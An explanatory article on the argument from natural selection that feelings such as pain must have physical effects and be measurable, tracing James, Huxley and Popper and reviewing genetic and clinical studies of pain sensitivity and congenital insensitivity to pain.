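# Whether Evolved Feelings Must Be Physically Measurable: The Argument from Natural Selection

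## What does the selection argument claim?

The selection argument, in the philosophy of mind, is that feelings must be physically measurable if they evolved by natural selection. Selection favours only what affects survival and reproduction, so if it shaped feelings such as pain and pleasure, they must have such effects. The argument's other premises are that anything that affects living bodies must be physical, and that anything physical is measurable in principle. The American psychologist and philosopher William James published an early version in 1879, and the philosopher Karl Popper defended another in the 1970s. Biologists, philosophers and at least one physicist still rely on parts of it, though they draw quite different conclusions. Some of the confusion arises because the word "pain" covers several things in everyday speech.

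### A burnt hand

When someone puts a hand on a hot stove, nerve endings in the skin called nociceptors turn the heat into electrical signals, which travel up the arm to the spinal cord and on to the brain by several routes. This signalling, called nociception, uses two kinds of nerve fibre. Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues (2010), in *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds*, heated volunteers' skin with a laser and calculated signal speeds of about 13 metres a second in the faster fibres and 0.8 metres a second in the slower ones. If the palm is 80 centimetres from the spinal cord, the fast signal arrives there after about 60 milliseconds and the slow one after a second, so a burn can cause two separate pains.

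Meanwhile, the arm has already moved. A circuit in the spinal cord links the incoming signal to the biceps without going through the brain. According to textbook accounts such as IU Pressbooks' *Reflexes*, people typically pull away before they register any pain. Laboratory timings roughly fit this. In *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans*, Thorell, Mahns and colleagues (2024) gave volunteers electric pulses in the sole of the foot. The reflex appeared in the leg muscle 65 to 137 milliseconds later, with an average of 91. Six volunteers asked to press a button as soon as they felt pain took about 259 milliseconds. Pressing a button also takes time, so the pain began somewhat earlier than that, but the experiment does not settle exactly when.

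The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" and adds in its notes that pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025) points out that nociception and pain can each occur without the other. For example, nociception often triggers small changes of posture that nobody notices, and people who have lost a limb may feel pain in the missing limb.

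Pain and withdrawal can also occur without each other. The volunteers whom Thorell and colleagues tested began to feel pain at a median current of 2.0 milliamperes, but the reflex needed 13.5, so a wide range of pulses hurt without moving the leg. After spinal injury, withdrawal can occur without pain. Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues (2023), in *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes*, aimed laser heat at the legs and feet of fifteen people with damaged spinal cords. The six whose injuries were complete rated the pain at zero, yet 70 to 77 per cent of the injured participants showed withdrawal reflexes. The nine people with incomplete injuries are too few to account for that percentage, so some of the reflexes must have occurred in people who felt no pain.

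### The hurt and how it relates to the body

A state is a feeling if there is something it is like to be in it. In a burn, the feeling is only the hurt, not the nerve signal or the jerk of the arm. Philosophers use the term phenomenal consciousness for having feelings or experiences of any kind. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, describe it as the subjective, "what it's like" quality of waking life. When a surgeon cauterises a wound under general anaesthetic, the patient's nociceptors still work, but the patient has no phenomenal consciousness of the burn.

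Philosophers disagree about how the hurt relates to everything else happening in the burnt person. Physicalism is the view that the hurt is a physical state, presumably some pattern of brain activity, or consists wholly of such states. On this view, the hurt has whatever effects the brain activity has. Interactionism is the view that the hurt is non-physical but has physical effects. On this view, the brain produces the hurt, and the hurt makes the person go to the cold tap. René Descartes held a view of this kind, and in 1649 he proposed that non-physical events slightly change the shape of the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain.

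Epiphenomenalists hold that brain activity both causes the hurt and sends the person to the tap, while the hurt itself causes nothing physical. James, who rejected the view, said it makes feelings like a shadow that accompanies a traveller without influencing the traveller's steps.

Anyone who thinks that brain activity and pain are two different things needs psychophysical laws to connect them. These are laws of nature that link kinds of brain state with kinds of feeling, for example a law that a burning pain occurs whenever certain neurons fire in a certain pattern. The philosopher Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, notes that epiphenomenalists need such laws to run only from brain to feeling, while interactionists need them to run both ways. Physicalists instead hold that the burning pain is the firing of those neurons, or is made up of it.

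How these views fit together also depends on causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The burnt person's walk to the tap can be traced back through the muscles, the motor nerves and the brain, and closure implies that this chain has no gap that only a non-physical hurt could fill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) gives a premise of this sort as the central motivation for epiphenomenalism. Someone who accepts closure and believes that feelings are not physical has difficulty explaining how feelings could affect behaviour. A physicalist can accept closure and still hold that the hurt helps cause the walk, since on that view the hurt is one of the physical causes.

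### The argument in six steps

With these terms the selection argument runs as follows.

1. Feelings are real.
2. Natural selection shaped them.
3. Selection can shape only what affects survival and reproduction.
4. So feelings have physical effects.
5. What has physical effects is physical. So feelings are physical.
6. What is physical is in principle measurable. So feelings are in principle measurable.

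Hardly anyone defends all six steps in that order, but each step has defenders. Biologists state step 3 most firmly. Selection works on what an animal does and on how its body fares, and Fitch and colleagues call it "blind to any posited inert inner contents". The biologist Lacalli (2024), in *Mental causation*, applies the point to the character of experience, arguing that if sensations had no direct influence on behaviour, selection could not adapt them to their functions. The philosophers Browning and Veit (2023), in *Optimism about Measuring Animal Feelings*, add step 2. They hold that animal feelings evolved because they benefit the animal, and infer that feelings must change its observable traits in ways selection can act on.

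Step 4 follows because surviving and reproducing are things that bodies do. The feeling's effect is more likely to be on later behavior, such as nursing the hand or avoiding the stove the following week, than on the jerk of the arm, which the spinal cord can produce alone. Fitch and colleagues give a similar example: if the painfulness of pain is necessary for learning to avoid the place where it happened, a creature without the feeling would fail to learn this.

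The premises before step 5 concern feelings and evolution. Step 5 adds a metaphysical premise, which people usually support by appeal to causal closure. The theory of natural selection doesn't rule out a non-physical cause, so long as it affects how many offspring an animal leaves. Step 6 adds a premise about what observers and their instruments could find out.

### Having effects, being physical, being measurable

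"Pain does something", "pain is a brain process" and "a good enough scanner could detect pain" answer different questions, though it is easy to slide from one to the next. The first is about causation, whether the hurt itself brings about any of what a burnt person does next. The second is about what the hurt is. The third is about what somebody else could learn about it, such as whether it is present and how strong it is.

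Each conclusion has its own opponents. Epiphenomenalists reject step 4 because they think that neural causes are sufficient to produce behaviour, and that selection favoured those causes, with feelings as a by-product. Interactionists reject step 5 because they hold that a non-physical mind acts on the body, and Popper used natural selection to argue for that view. People who regard feelings as private resist step 6. For example, Rowan and three co-authors wrote in a 2021 review of research on animal sentience that feelings are "available only to the animal (or human) experiencing them".

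Popper's position shows most clearly that the conclusions are separable, since he used evolution to argue that minds have effects but declined to treat them as physical. Other writers who accept that feelings have effects take different positions. Lacalli works through a thought experiment in which conscious sensations belong to the electromagnetic fields that neurons generate, which are physical in the ordinary sense. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), accepts James's argument and thinks it suggests new dynamical laws associated with consciousness, beyond those physicists now have. Whether a feeling governed by such laws would count as physical depends largely on how broadly one defines the word.

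The claim that feelings are measurable does not depend on physicalism either. Browning and Veit argue that if subjective experiences have causal effects, then "at least in theory" scientists can study and measure them. They also deny that any boundary separates the mental from the material, but their inference does not depend on that denial. An interactionist could accept the inference and measure a non-physical pain by its effects on behaviour. An epiphenomenalist, who thinks pain has no physical effects, could at most measure brain activity and infer the pain from a psychophysical law, if someone had established one. On Browning and Veit's reading, Rowan and colleagues accept in their review that feelings evolved to play a part in animals' lives, but they still doubt that anyone can prove conclusively that a given animal has them.

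### Proof or best explanation

The six steps form a deductive argument: if the premises are true, the conclusion must be too, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise. Popper's version is also deductive. Mørch reconstructs it as follows: feelings evolved; if epiphenomenalism is true, feelings are useless; useless features do not evolve; therefore epiphenomenalism is false. This version concludes only that feelings have effects and includes no claim about what they are made of. It also depends entirely on its general premises, so a single kind of useless feature that did evolve would make it unsound.

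James instead argued by abduction, also called inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abduction gives the example of two friends, Tim and Harry, who have had a terrible row and are then seen jogging together. The best explanation is that they have made up. This is reasonable to believe, but the evidence doesn't guarantee it, since they might be running together to settle who owes whom money.

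James wanted to explain why burns, wounds and suffocation feel bad, while food when hungry and rest when tired feel good. The philosopher William Robinson calls this pattern a smooth correlation between how useful a stimulus is and how pleasant it feels. In *James's Evolutionary Argument*, he sets out the reasoning in three claims: the correlation exists, nothing would explain it if pleasantness and painfulness had no effects on behaviour, and natural selection explains it if they do have effects. If enjoyment influenced behaviour, an animal that enjoyed being burnt would leave its paw in the fire, and its kind would die out. But if enjoyment had no influence, the animal could enjoy every burn while its reflexes pulled the paw to safety, and selection could not act on the mismatch between the pleasure and the harm.

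Mørch states the middle claim more cautiously. On her reading of James, epiphenomenalism is compatible with the pattern but makes it less probable. In the notation of probability, where the bar means "given":

P(pattern | selection, and feelings have effects) > P(pattern | selection, and feelings have no effects)

An inequality of this sort is evidence that feelings have effects, not proof, and the evidence is stronger the further apart the two probabilities are. An epiphenomenalist has to find a false premise to answer Popper, but can answer James while accepting that burns hurt and that selection is at work, by arguing that the pattern is no easier to explain if the pain has effects.

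## Where did the argument come from?

James's 1879 paper was a reply to the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, a leading defender of Darwin. In a lecture in Belfast five years earlier, Huxley had described people and other animals as "conscious automata". He was defending epiphenomenalism, which James and his opponents usually called the "automaton theory".

### Huxley's frogs and the steam whistle

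In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, Huxley (1874) started from Descartes's view that animals other than humans are machines without consciousness. Huxley agreed that they are machines but thought they were probably conscious. He reasoned that human consciousness was unlikely to have appeared suddenly, without simpler forms before it, and that other vertebrates have a less developed version of the part of the brain it seems to depend on.

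Most of Huxley's evidence came from injured frogs. When an experimenter cuts a frog's spinal cord in the middle of the back and dabs acid on the skin below the cut, the frog wipes it off with the foot on that side. If someone holds that foot, the frog eventually uses the other one. He argued that the frog feels no pain there, since people with similar injuries feel nothing below the injury. A frog that has lost only the front part of its brain can also swim when thrown into water, and if it is sitting on a hand that slowly turns over, it climbs carefully round to the other side.

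Huxley added the case of a French sergeant whose skull a bullet had fractured in battle. Every few weeks the man went into an abnormal state that lasted 15 to 30 hours. He showed no sign of pain when his physician, Dr Mesnet, stuck pins into him or gave him strong electric shocks, yet he still dressed, smoked and wrote a letter to his general. Once he sang three songs perfectly, then drank a tumbler of strong vinegar and water without a grimace. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the sergeant was unconscious at these times. He thought it impossible to prove the presence or absence of consciousness anywhere but in one's own brain. He relied on the evidence from frogs to make it reasonable to assume that the sergeant was unconscious.

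He concluded that an animal's consciousness is related to its body "simply as a collateral product of its working", and can no more change that working than a steam whistle can change the working of a locomotive. He thought the same reasoning "holds equally good of men". On this view, when someone decides to stand up, a brain state causes both the standing up and the feeling of deciding. The Spectator quoted the whistle sentence that November as an especially lucid and forcible statement of the doctrine. The comparison is slightly inexact, since a real whistle uses some of the engine's steam.

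The frog experiments support a weaker conclusion than Huxley drew from them. At most, they show that wiping, swimming and balancing can happen without feeling, which leaves open whether feeling affects anything else an animal does. Huxley wrote that a frog performs its gymnastics "quite as well without consciousness", but he also reported that a frog without the front of its brain never moves unless something touches it, and will starve rather than feed itself. The loss of brain tissue could explain this inactivity just as well as a loss of feeling could, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

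Huxley also denied being a materialist, because he could not conceive of matter existing without a mind to picture it. He did not ask how natural selection could have produced a consciousness that does nothing. He mentioned the struggle for existence, but only to say that it must involve a "frightful quantity of pain", and that he would therefore be glad if Descartes had been right about animals.

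### Why the view appealed to physiologists

By the 1870s physiologists had explained many movements as reflexes. Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, writes that the automaton theory attracted a new generation of physiologists who wanted to extend this mechanical account to voluntary action. If the spinal cord is a machine with a few reflexes, the upper brain might be one with many.

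James recalls in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that as a medical student in 1869 he began an essay defending the view that thoughts have no effect on what the body does, but gave it up when he realised that he had no proof. If the view were true, he writes, someone who knew everything about Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings could explain every pen stroke in the manuscript of *Hamlet*, including the corrections, without mentioning his thoughts. Those thoughts would have accompanied the writing as an "epiphenomenon", a word that James seems to have been the first to use in this sense, according to Klein.

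The theory also let scientists keep feelings out of physical explanations. James thought this was a large part of its appeal to people trained in laboratories. He reported hearing "a most intelligent biologist" call on scientists to protest against any recognition of consciousness in scientific work.

Another reason was that nobody could picture how a feeling might move matter. The physician Charles Mercier challenged his readers to imagine "the idea of a beefsteak binding two molecules together". The mathematician William Clifford compared a mental link between two physical events to a train held together by friendship between the stoker and the guard instead of a coupling.

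None of this persuaded James. He pointed out that the argument from reflexes can also run in the opposite direction. Some physiologists of the time reasoned that since consciousness guides the upper brain, the spinal cord must have a little consciousness too. As for the beefsteak, he replied that since David Hume it had been just as hard to imagine anything binding two molecules together, even though scientists can state the laws by which molecules move. These replies remove reasons for believing the automaton theory but do not show that it is false.

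### The use of a conscious brain

In *Are We Automata?* (1879), James called both the automaton theory and the common-sense view "conceptions of the possible" and looked for circumstantial evidence that might favour one of them. He began with evolution, arguing that consciousness has developed slowly through the animal series and "resembles in this all organs that have a use". The automaton theory implies that consciousness has no use, so finding one would refute the theory.

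James proposed that consciousness is useful because it steers the brain. A frog without its upper brain responds so regularly that a physiologist can make it croak or crawl on demand, but nobody can predict what an intact frog will do. James inferred that a complex brain is unstable, which lets it respond to very slight differences in its surroundings but also makes it as likely to do something crazy as something sensible. He compared it to dice thrown forever on a table, and suggested that consciousness loads the dice by strengthening the nerve processes that serve the animal's interests and weakening the others.

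In support, he noted that consciousness is most intense when people hesitate, for example before a dangerous leap, and faintest when they act from habit. He also pointed to animals that gradually recover abilities after losing part of the brain, as if something were correcting their errors.

Much of this is weak, as James partly saw. He warned in a footnote that ordinary physiology might explain the recoveries. Near the end of the paper he conceded that an unstable brain might act appropriately on average without help from consciousness, which would then have much less steering to do. He also supposed that habits formed under conscious guidance pass to offspring, leaving natural selection less to do. Many naturalists believed this in 1879, but biologists have since abandoned it, and James left the passage out of the corresponding chapter in 1890.

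### Why burning might have been a delight

The part philosophers still discuss is a single paragraph about pleasure and pain, which James reprinted in 1890 with only small changes. In it, he presents the smooth correlation as a rule that all the "fundamental vital processes" fit. Besides burns, wounds and suffocation, his unpleasant examples include starvation, lack of drink and sleep, work when exhausted, inflammation and poisoning. His pleasant examples include exercise after rest and having "a sound skin and unbroken bones at all times".

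James credited the explanation to the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who had suggested that natural selection would kill off any breed of animal that enjoyed what was bad for it. James wrote that an animal that took enough pleasure in suffocating to put its head under water would "enjoy a longevity of four or five minutes".

As with the animal that enjoys being burnt, this explanation works only if the pleasure changes what the animal does. James therefore said that if pleasures and pains have no effects, "one does not see" why burning might not be a thrill and breathing an agony. Klein counts Spencer among the epiphenomenalists whom James was attacking. If Klein is right, Spencer's explanation of the pattern relied on effects that his own theory ruled out.

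James allowed one other explanation, that some rational harmony had matched feelings to benefits in advance. He set it aside because the scientific defenders of the automaton theory would have scoffed at it. This reason works against those opponents, but it isn't an independent reason to reject the harmony.

He knew the rule had exceptions, but thought they concerned experiences that are either not vital or not universal. Drunkenness is harmful and many people enjoy it, but few animals have ever had the chance to die from drinking. He cited the physiologist Fick's remark that if all the rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it or have nerves that could tolerate it.

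A footnote to the 1879 paper contains a more serious difficulty. James thought it was a universal law that blocking a nervous discharge produces an unpleasant feeling. Breathing depends on such discharges, so the agony of suffocation could be a mere symptom of the blockage. If the same held for other pains, an epiphenomenalist could explain at least some of the pattern without assuming that feelings have any effects.

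James replied that even if this is true of breathing, it need not be true of hesitant actions, or of feelings such as hunger that are not tied to a movement. He added that breathing may have become automatic through habits that feeling once guided. That suggestion depends on the discredited idea that habits are inherited. The other two replies imply only that the epiphenomenalist's account might not cover every case. James dropped the footnote, and the objection with it, from his more famous 1890 book.

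### Two objections in one

Klein separates two objections that are mixed together in James's text. The general objection is that natural selection could not have shaped consciousness of any kind if it had no effects. Klein regards this as uncontroversial. Most epiphenomenalists today accept it and say that consciousness evolved in some other way.

The specific objection concerns only the pleasures and pains that accompany vital processes. Klein identifies three features of these feelings that made James think selection had shaped them. Their pattern is inherited, it matches the brain states that register harm and benefit, and it is much the same in everybody. A taste for music is not uniform in this way, so the argument does not cover it. Klein thinks by-products of evolution are unlikely to show such an orderly pattern.

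The two objections also differ in what effects feelings must have to meet them. For the general one, any useful effect would do, such as steadying an unstable brain, as James proposed. Feelings can explain the pattern in the specific objection only if unpleasant ones drive animals away from things and pleasant ones draw them closer. The specific objection therefore doesn't depend on James's doubtful picture of the brain as a set of dice.

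### Robinson's reconstruction

Robinson sets out James's reasoning in three claims, J1 to J3, which are a version of the specific objection. J1 is that the smooth correlation exists. J2 is that nothing would explain it if feelings had no effects on behaviour, and J3 is that natural selection can explain it if they do. His conclusion, J4, is that the hypothesis that pleasures and pains have effects is better than the hypothesis that they have none.

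The fact to be explained, J1, is that feelings match what is good or bad for an animal. It is easy to confuse with the fact that animals mostly approach what is good for them and avoid what is bad, where "approaching" includes staying near something or going back to it. Robinson calls this match between usefulness and behaviour a high correlation. An epiphenomenalist can easily explain it, since selection acts on behaviour whatever causes it, but why feelings match as well is still a puzzle.

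The correlation is also rough. The philosopher Joseph Corabi argued that James should have used the most precise evidence available, such as the exact feeling that follows an exact type of cut. Robinson disagrees, because once a cut feels unpleasant enough to make an animal avoid it, there is little selection pressure on the exact degree of unpleasantness. J1 requires only a general match, with severe injuries hurting more than slight ones, and selection would favour that.

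J4 compares two hypotheses, so it could be true even if the better one has serious problems. Robinson is not persuaded that epiphenomenalism is false, but he calls the argument formidable because epiphenomenalists must either find another explanation of the correlation or show that their rivals cannot explain it either.

### What James left open

James's argument stopped at J4. Robinson notes that James mentioned neither physicalism nor interactionism, both of which accept that feelings have effects, and that any conclusion favouring either is an addition to the argument. Whether physicalism can explain the correlation is disputed.

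James did not call feelings physical. In 1879 he wrote that "feeling and nerve-tremor are disparate", and that he felt this even more strongly than Huxley and Clifford did. In 1890 he said that how consciousness might act on nerve currents "must remain at present unsolved". He also did not claim that instruments could detect feelings. He expected that for years to come people would have to use their feelings, or the movements they observed, as evidence of what was happening in the brain. In 1879 he judged it "the slighter error" to regard conscious beings as actively pursuing their interests.

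### Popper's version

Popper was much more confident in *Materialism Criticized*, a chapter of a book he published in 1977 with the neurophysiologist John Eccles. He called physical things World 1, experiences World 2, and products of the mind, such as languages and theories, World 3. Huxley and Clifford had both believed that World 1 is closed, meaning that nothing outside it affects it. Popper argued that Darwinians cannot combine this belief with epiphenomenalism.

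Popper based the argument on four principles:

1. Natural selection is the only known theory that can explain how purposeful processes arose.
2. It is concerned with physical survival, and so with effects in World 1.
3. If it is to account for experiences, it must explain how their evolution gave animals instruments for survival.
4. Any explanation by natural selection is incomplete, because it assumes competing mutations and selection pressures that are partly unknown.

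Popper thought that materialists in particular had to accept the first two, and that epiphenomenalists could not meet the demand in the third. Epiphenomenalists must say that when a man reads a book, only the change in his brain affects what he does next, and the experience of reading is irrelevant. Popper objected that this leaves them unable to explain in Darwinian terms how experience evolved, an argument he called "decisive."

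In 1978 Popper put it more briefly: "If Huxley had been right, mind would be useless", and so it could not have evolved by natural selection. Mørch's four-step reconstruction is based on this passage. Its third step, that useless features do not evolve, is broader than Popper's claim, which is only about evolution by natural selection. Popper's claim is easier to defend, but he also needs the premise that natural selection, rather than some other evolutionary process, produced the mind, and an epiphenomenalist can reject that premise.

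*Consciousness and biological evolution* (Lindahl, 1997) examines James and Popper as developing a single argument for mind-brain interaction. Both make the general objection, but only James's specific objection uses the fact that harmful things tend to hurt as evidence. Popper suggested that pain might be a warning signal, but his 1977 case against Huxley would work equally well if the warning felt pleasant, as long as it helped the animal survive.

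Popper also went further than James. He believed that experiences had evolved because of their effects on the physical world, and he gave up the closure of World 1 to make room for those effects. The book's subtitle is *An Argument for Interactionism*, and its publisher's description gives the example of a difficult letter, where the writer's mind acts on the writer's body and, through a chain of physical events, on the recipient's mind. Eccles and Popper stressed that they could not solve the mind-body problem and that very little was known about how this interaction works. In the chapter's *Conclusion*, Popper conceded that it did not seem possible to tell empirically whether mind and brain interact or are identical.

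## How does natural selection act on a trait such as pain?

James and Popper both relied on a claim about what natural selection can produce, and testing that claim requires a more exact account of selection than either gave. In 1978 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin summarised the theory in three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes. Individuals must differ. Offspring must on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. Different variants must leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in later generations.

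Darwin used the legs of wolves as an example of natural selection. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and raise more cubs, which also tend to have long legs. Sensitivity to pain could evolve in the same way if some animals flinch sooner than others, their young take after them, and how soon they flinch affects how many young they raise.

The conditions have exceptions. A variant can spread without leaving more offspring if it reproduces in half the time. A population can also meet all three conditions and stay the same because selection removes both extremes. This may be common with pain, since an animal that hardly notices injuries will accumulate them, while one that reacts to every light touch will have little time to eat. Even if sensitivity has stayed the same for a million years, selection may have been acting on it the whole time.

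### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders use a simple formula to predict how far a trait will shift in one generation:

R = h²S

Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, defines the terms as follows. The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the animals that become parents minus the average of the whole population they came from. The response to selection, R, is the average of the offspring minus the average of that same population. The heritability, h², is the share of the population's variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on, and it lies between 0 and 1.

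Suppose a hypothetical population of animals lives among harmless thorns and has an average pain threshold, the weakest stimulus that hurts, of 50 units. Animals with higher thresholds waste less time flinching and raise more young, so the parents of the next generation have an average threshold of 55. The selection differential is the difference between these averages, 5. If the heritability is 0.4, the response is 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the offspring have an average threshold of 52. The other 3 units came from things the parents could not pass on, such as skin that had hardened on rough ground.

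A heritability of 0.4 means that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in a trait within one population, not that 40 per cent of an animal's pain comes from its genes. Nearly everyone can feel pain, so heritability studies of pain concern why some people are more sensitive than others. They reveal little about how the capacity for pain arose.

The equation also has limits. Houchmandzadeh points out that it relies on the parents' genotypes following a bell curve, which nobody can check directly. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, a study of when wild red deer give birth, warns that the equation leaves out selection on other traits that share genes with the one being measured. This second limit matters a great deal for feelings.

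### Differences in sensitivity run in families

Researchers usually estimate heritability in people by comparing twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins are, genes are probably the reason. A rough estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the correlation in identical twins and the correlation in fraternal twins. If pain thresholds correlated at 0.5 in identical twins and 0.3 in fraternal twins, the heritability would be about 0.4.

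Estimates of the heritability of pain vary widely. Horjales-Araujo and Dahl (2015), in *Is the Experience of Thermal Pain Genetics Dependent?*, cite estimates of more than 60 per cent for the cold-pressor test, in which volunteers put a hand in icy water, but only 26 per cent for heat pain. *Are Individual Learning Experiences More Important Than Heritable Tendencies?* describes a twin experiment in which Angst and colleagues tested 81 identical and 31 fraternal pairs and put the heritability of cold tolerance at 49 per cent. They could attribute only 24 per cent of the variation in the threshold at which heat began to hurt, and 32 per cent for cold, to genes and environment combined.

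In the other experiment, Nielsen and colleagues tested 53 identical and 39 fraternal pairs. *Are Individual Learning Experiences* puts the genetic share at 7 per cent for cold pain and 3 per cent for heat pain. These figures are hard to reconcile with the higher ones. The lower figures may cover only genes that affect both kinds of pain, since *Nature and Nurture of Human Pain* reports that the genetic contributions to cold and heat pain overlap very little.

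Experiments on mice avoid some of these problems, because researchers can keep the animals' environments the same. According to *Pain Genes*, comparisons of 11 inbred strains on 12 pain tests gave genetic contributions of 30 to 76 per cent. These are probably upper limits, since the strains differed greatly in genes but hardly at all in environment. Strains that were more sensitive to heat tended to be less sensitive to pressure, so pain sensitivity is not a single trait that selection could raise or lower.

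Toikumo, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Gene discovery and pleiotropic architecture of chronic pain*, combined data on 1,235,695 people of European ancestry and found 343 places in the genome where variants were associated with chronic pain, 92 of them new. Many genes therefore seem to be involved, most with small effects. *Decoding chronic pain*, a review from 2026, puts the heritability of chronic pain at about 7 to 59 per cent, depending on the kind of pain and how researchers study it.

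*SLC45A4 is a pain gene encoding a neuronal polyamine transporter* (Middleton, Markússon and colleagues, 2025) links a gene to people's pain ratings and examines it in the nerves of mice. The researchers used data on 132,552 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Those with chronic pain had rated their worst pain from 0 to 10, and the researchers scored everyone else as 0. They found that variants in the gene SLC45A4 were associated with the ratings, and confirmed this in two other large genetic databases. The gene codes for a protein that moves polyamines across the cell membrane. Polyamines are small molecules that affect how easily neurons fire.

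The team then bred mice without the gene. Seven of these mice took longer than 15 normal mice to lift a paw from a plate at 48 or 50 °C, though not at 53 °C, and they reacted normally to a pinprick. One type of nociceptor also fired less in response to heat. It is less clear how the human variants work. One of them changes a single amino acid in the protein, but when the researchers made that change in cultured cells, the protein still moved polyamines as well as before.

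Together, these studies show that pain sensitivity meets Lewontin's first two conditions, at least in people and mice. But they rely on what people report and how mice behave. People who rate their pain at 8 are presumably describing a feeling, but if the gene affects that feeling, it does so through the nerves.

### Children who have never felt pain

The third condition, a difference in reproduction, is much harder to study. The best-known evidence comes from people born unable to feel pain.

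*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes a ten-year-old boy in northern Pakistan who performed in the street, putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died at about 14 after jumping off the roof of a house, before the researchers could examine him. They went on to study six children, aged 4 to 14, from three families in the same region.

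None of the six had ever felt pain anywhere in the body. When a doctor squeezed their Achilles tendons or took blood, they felt it but didn't find it unpleasant. They could feel touch, warmth, cold and tickling, and the reflexes the doctors tested were normal. The older ones had learned when other people expect pain, and acted hurt after football tackles.

All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Two had been scalded as small children without feeling pain. Most had suffered broken bones or bone infections, which adults discovered only because the child was limping or had stopped using a limb.

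The cause was a fault in the gene SCN9A, which cells use to make a sodium channel called Nav1.7. Sodium channels are pores in the cell membrane that open to let a neuron fire, and nociceptors contain a lot of Nav1.7. Each family had a different mutation, and each affected child had inherited a faulty copy of the gene from each parent. The parents, who each had one working copy, felt pain normally. In cultured cells, the normal gene produced a peak current of about 373 picoamperes per picofarad, a measure that adjusts for cell size. The three mutant versions produced 5 or 6, not significantly more than the 3 in cells with no added Nav1.7.

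Other researchers have since found similar cases. *Functional confirmation that the R1488* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* reports over 30 SCN9A mutations that cause the condition. *SCN9A variant in a family of mixed breed dogs* describes two dogs from one litter that carried a variant in the same gene, did not react to painful stimuli, and had suffered fractures and burns.

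Such injuries probably reduce an animal's chances of leaving offspring in the wild, but the direct evidence for this is limited. MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, a health guide from the US National Library of Medicine, reports that repeated injuries often shorten the lives of people with the condition. But Cox and colleagues wrote that there was no reported increase in early deaths in the families they studied. Six children are too few to settle the matter, and they had access to medical care that no wild animal has. Cox and colleagues also did not count how many children affected adults have, which is what selection depends on.

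A gene can also affect survival in several ways. Mice with no Nav1.7 anywhere in the body die shortly after birth because they fail to feed, but mice that lack it only in their nociceptors survive with higher pain thresholds. The newborns' deaths therefore have little to do with pain. Many people with the condition also cannot smell, and a newborn mouse that cannot smell may have trouble finding milk. Someone who knew only that the mutation kills mice might wrongly conclude that the loss of pain kills them.

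The more important question for the selection argument is what the children were missing. Cox and colleagues thought it most likely that the children's nociceptors failed to fire properly. According to the study of the two dogs, more recent work suggests that the nociceptors respond largely as usual and the signal fails where they connect with the spinal cord. On either account the usual signal does not reach the brain, so the children's injuries could have come from the lack of that signal, the lack of felt pain, or both.

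One patient's history also shows that the mutation does not completely remove the capacity for pain. *Case Report* describes a 37-year-old woman with the condition who had never felt ordinary pain. After giving birth, she developed symptoms of the kind nerve damage can cause, and she readily called them pain. Her brain could evidently produce the feeling, even though burns and broken bones had never triggered it.

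### A painless life in Scotland

*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a different mutation, which was found because a patient in Inverness did not need painkillers. The patient, a 66-year-old woman, had a thumb operation that normally hurts a great deal afterwards, but she took only paracetamol and rated her pain at 0 out of 10. After a hip replacement the year before, she had rated her pain at 0 every time except for a single 1.

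She told doctors she had often burnt herself and noticed only when she smelled her flesh burning. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow". She also scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She often forgot words mid-sentence.

The researchers found that she lacked about 8,000 letters of DNA near the gene FAAH. The missing stretch included part of a neighbouring gene, which they named FAAH-OUT. She also carried a common variant of FAAH that makes it less active. FAAH produces an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than the average of four other people, and about three times as much of two related substances.

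Her son inherited the deletion but not the common variant, and reported being partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter lacked the deletion and felt pain normally. This is what one would expect if the deletion causes the insensitivity and the variant strengthens it, but one family is a small sample.

The case is weak evidence that pain is necessary for survival. The woman had broken a wrist without pain and had many scars, but she had two children and reached her late sixties fit and active. Her wounds healed quickly, which might have made up for some of the extra injuries. The deletion also seems to have affected her mood and memory, so if it changed how many descendants people leave, nobody could tell from this family which effect was responsible.

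### When less pain is an advantage

The southern grasshopper mouse offers better evidence that selection has changed responses to painful things. It lives in the Sonoran Desert and eats Arizona bark scorpions, which sting it when it attacks them. People describe the sting as an immediate burning followed by long-lasting, throbbing pain. *Defensive Venoms*, a 2020 review, reports that the mice have evolved resistance to both the toxins that can kill and those that cause pain.

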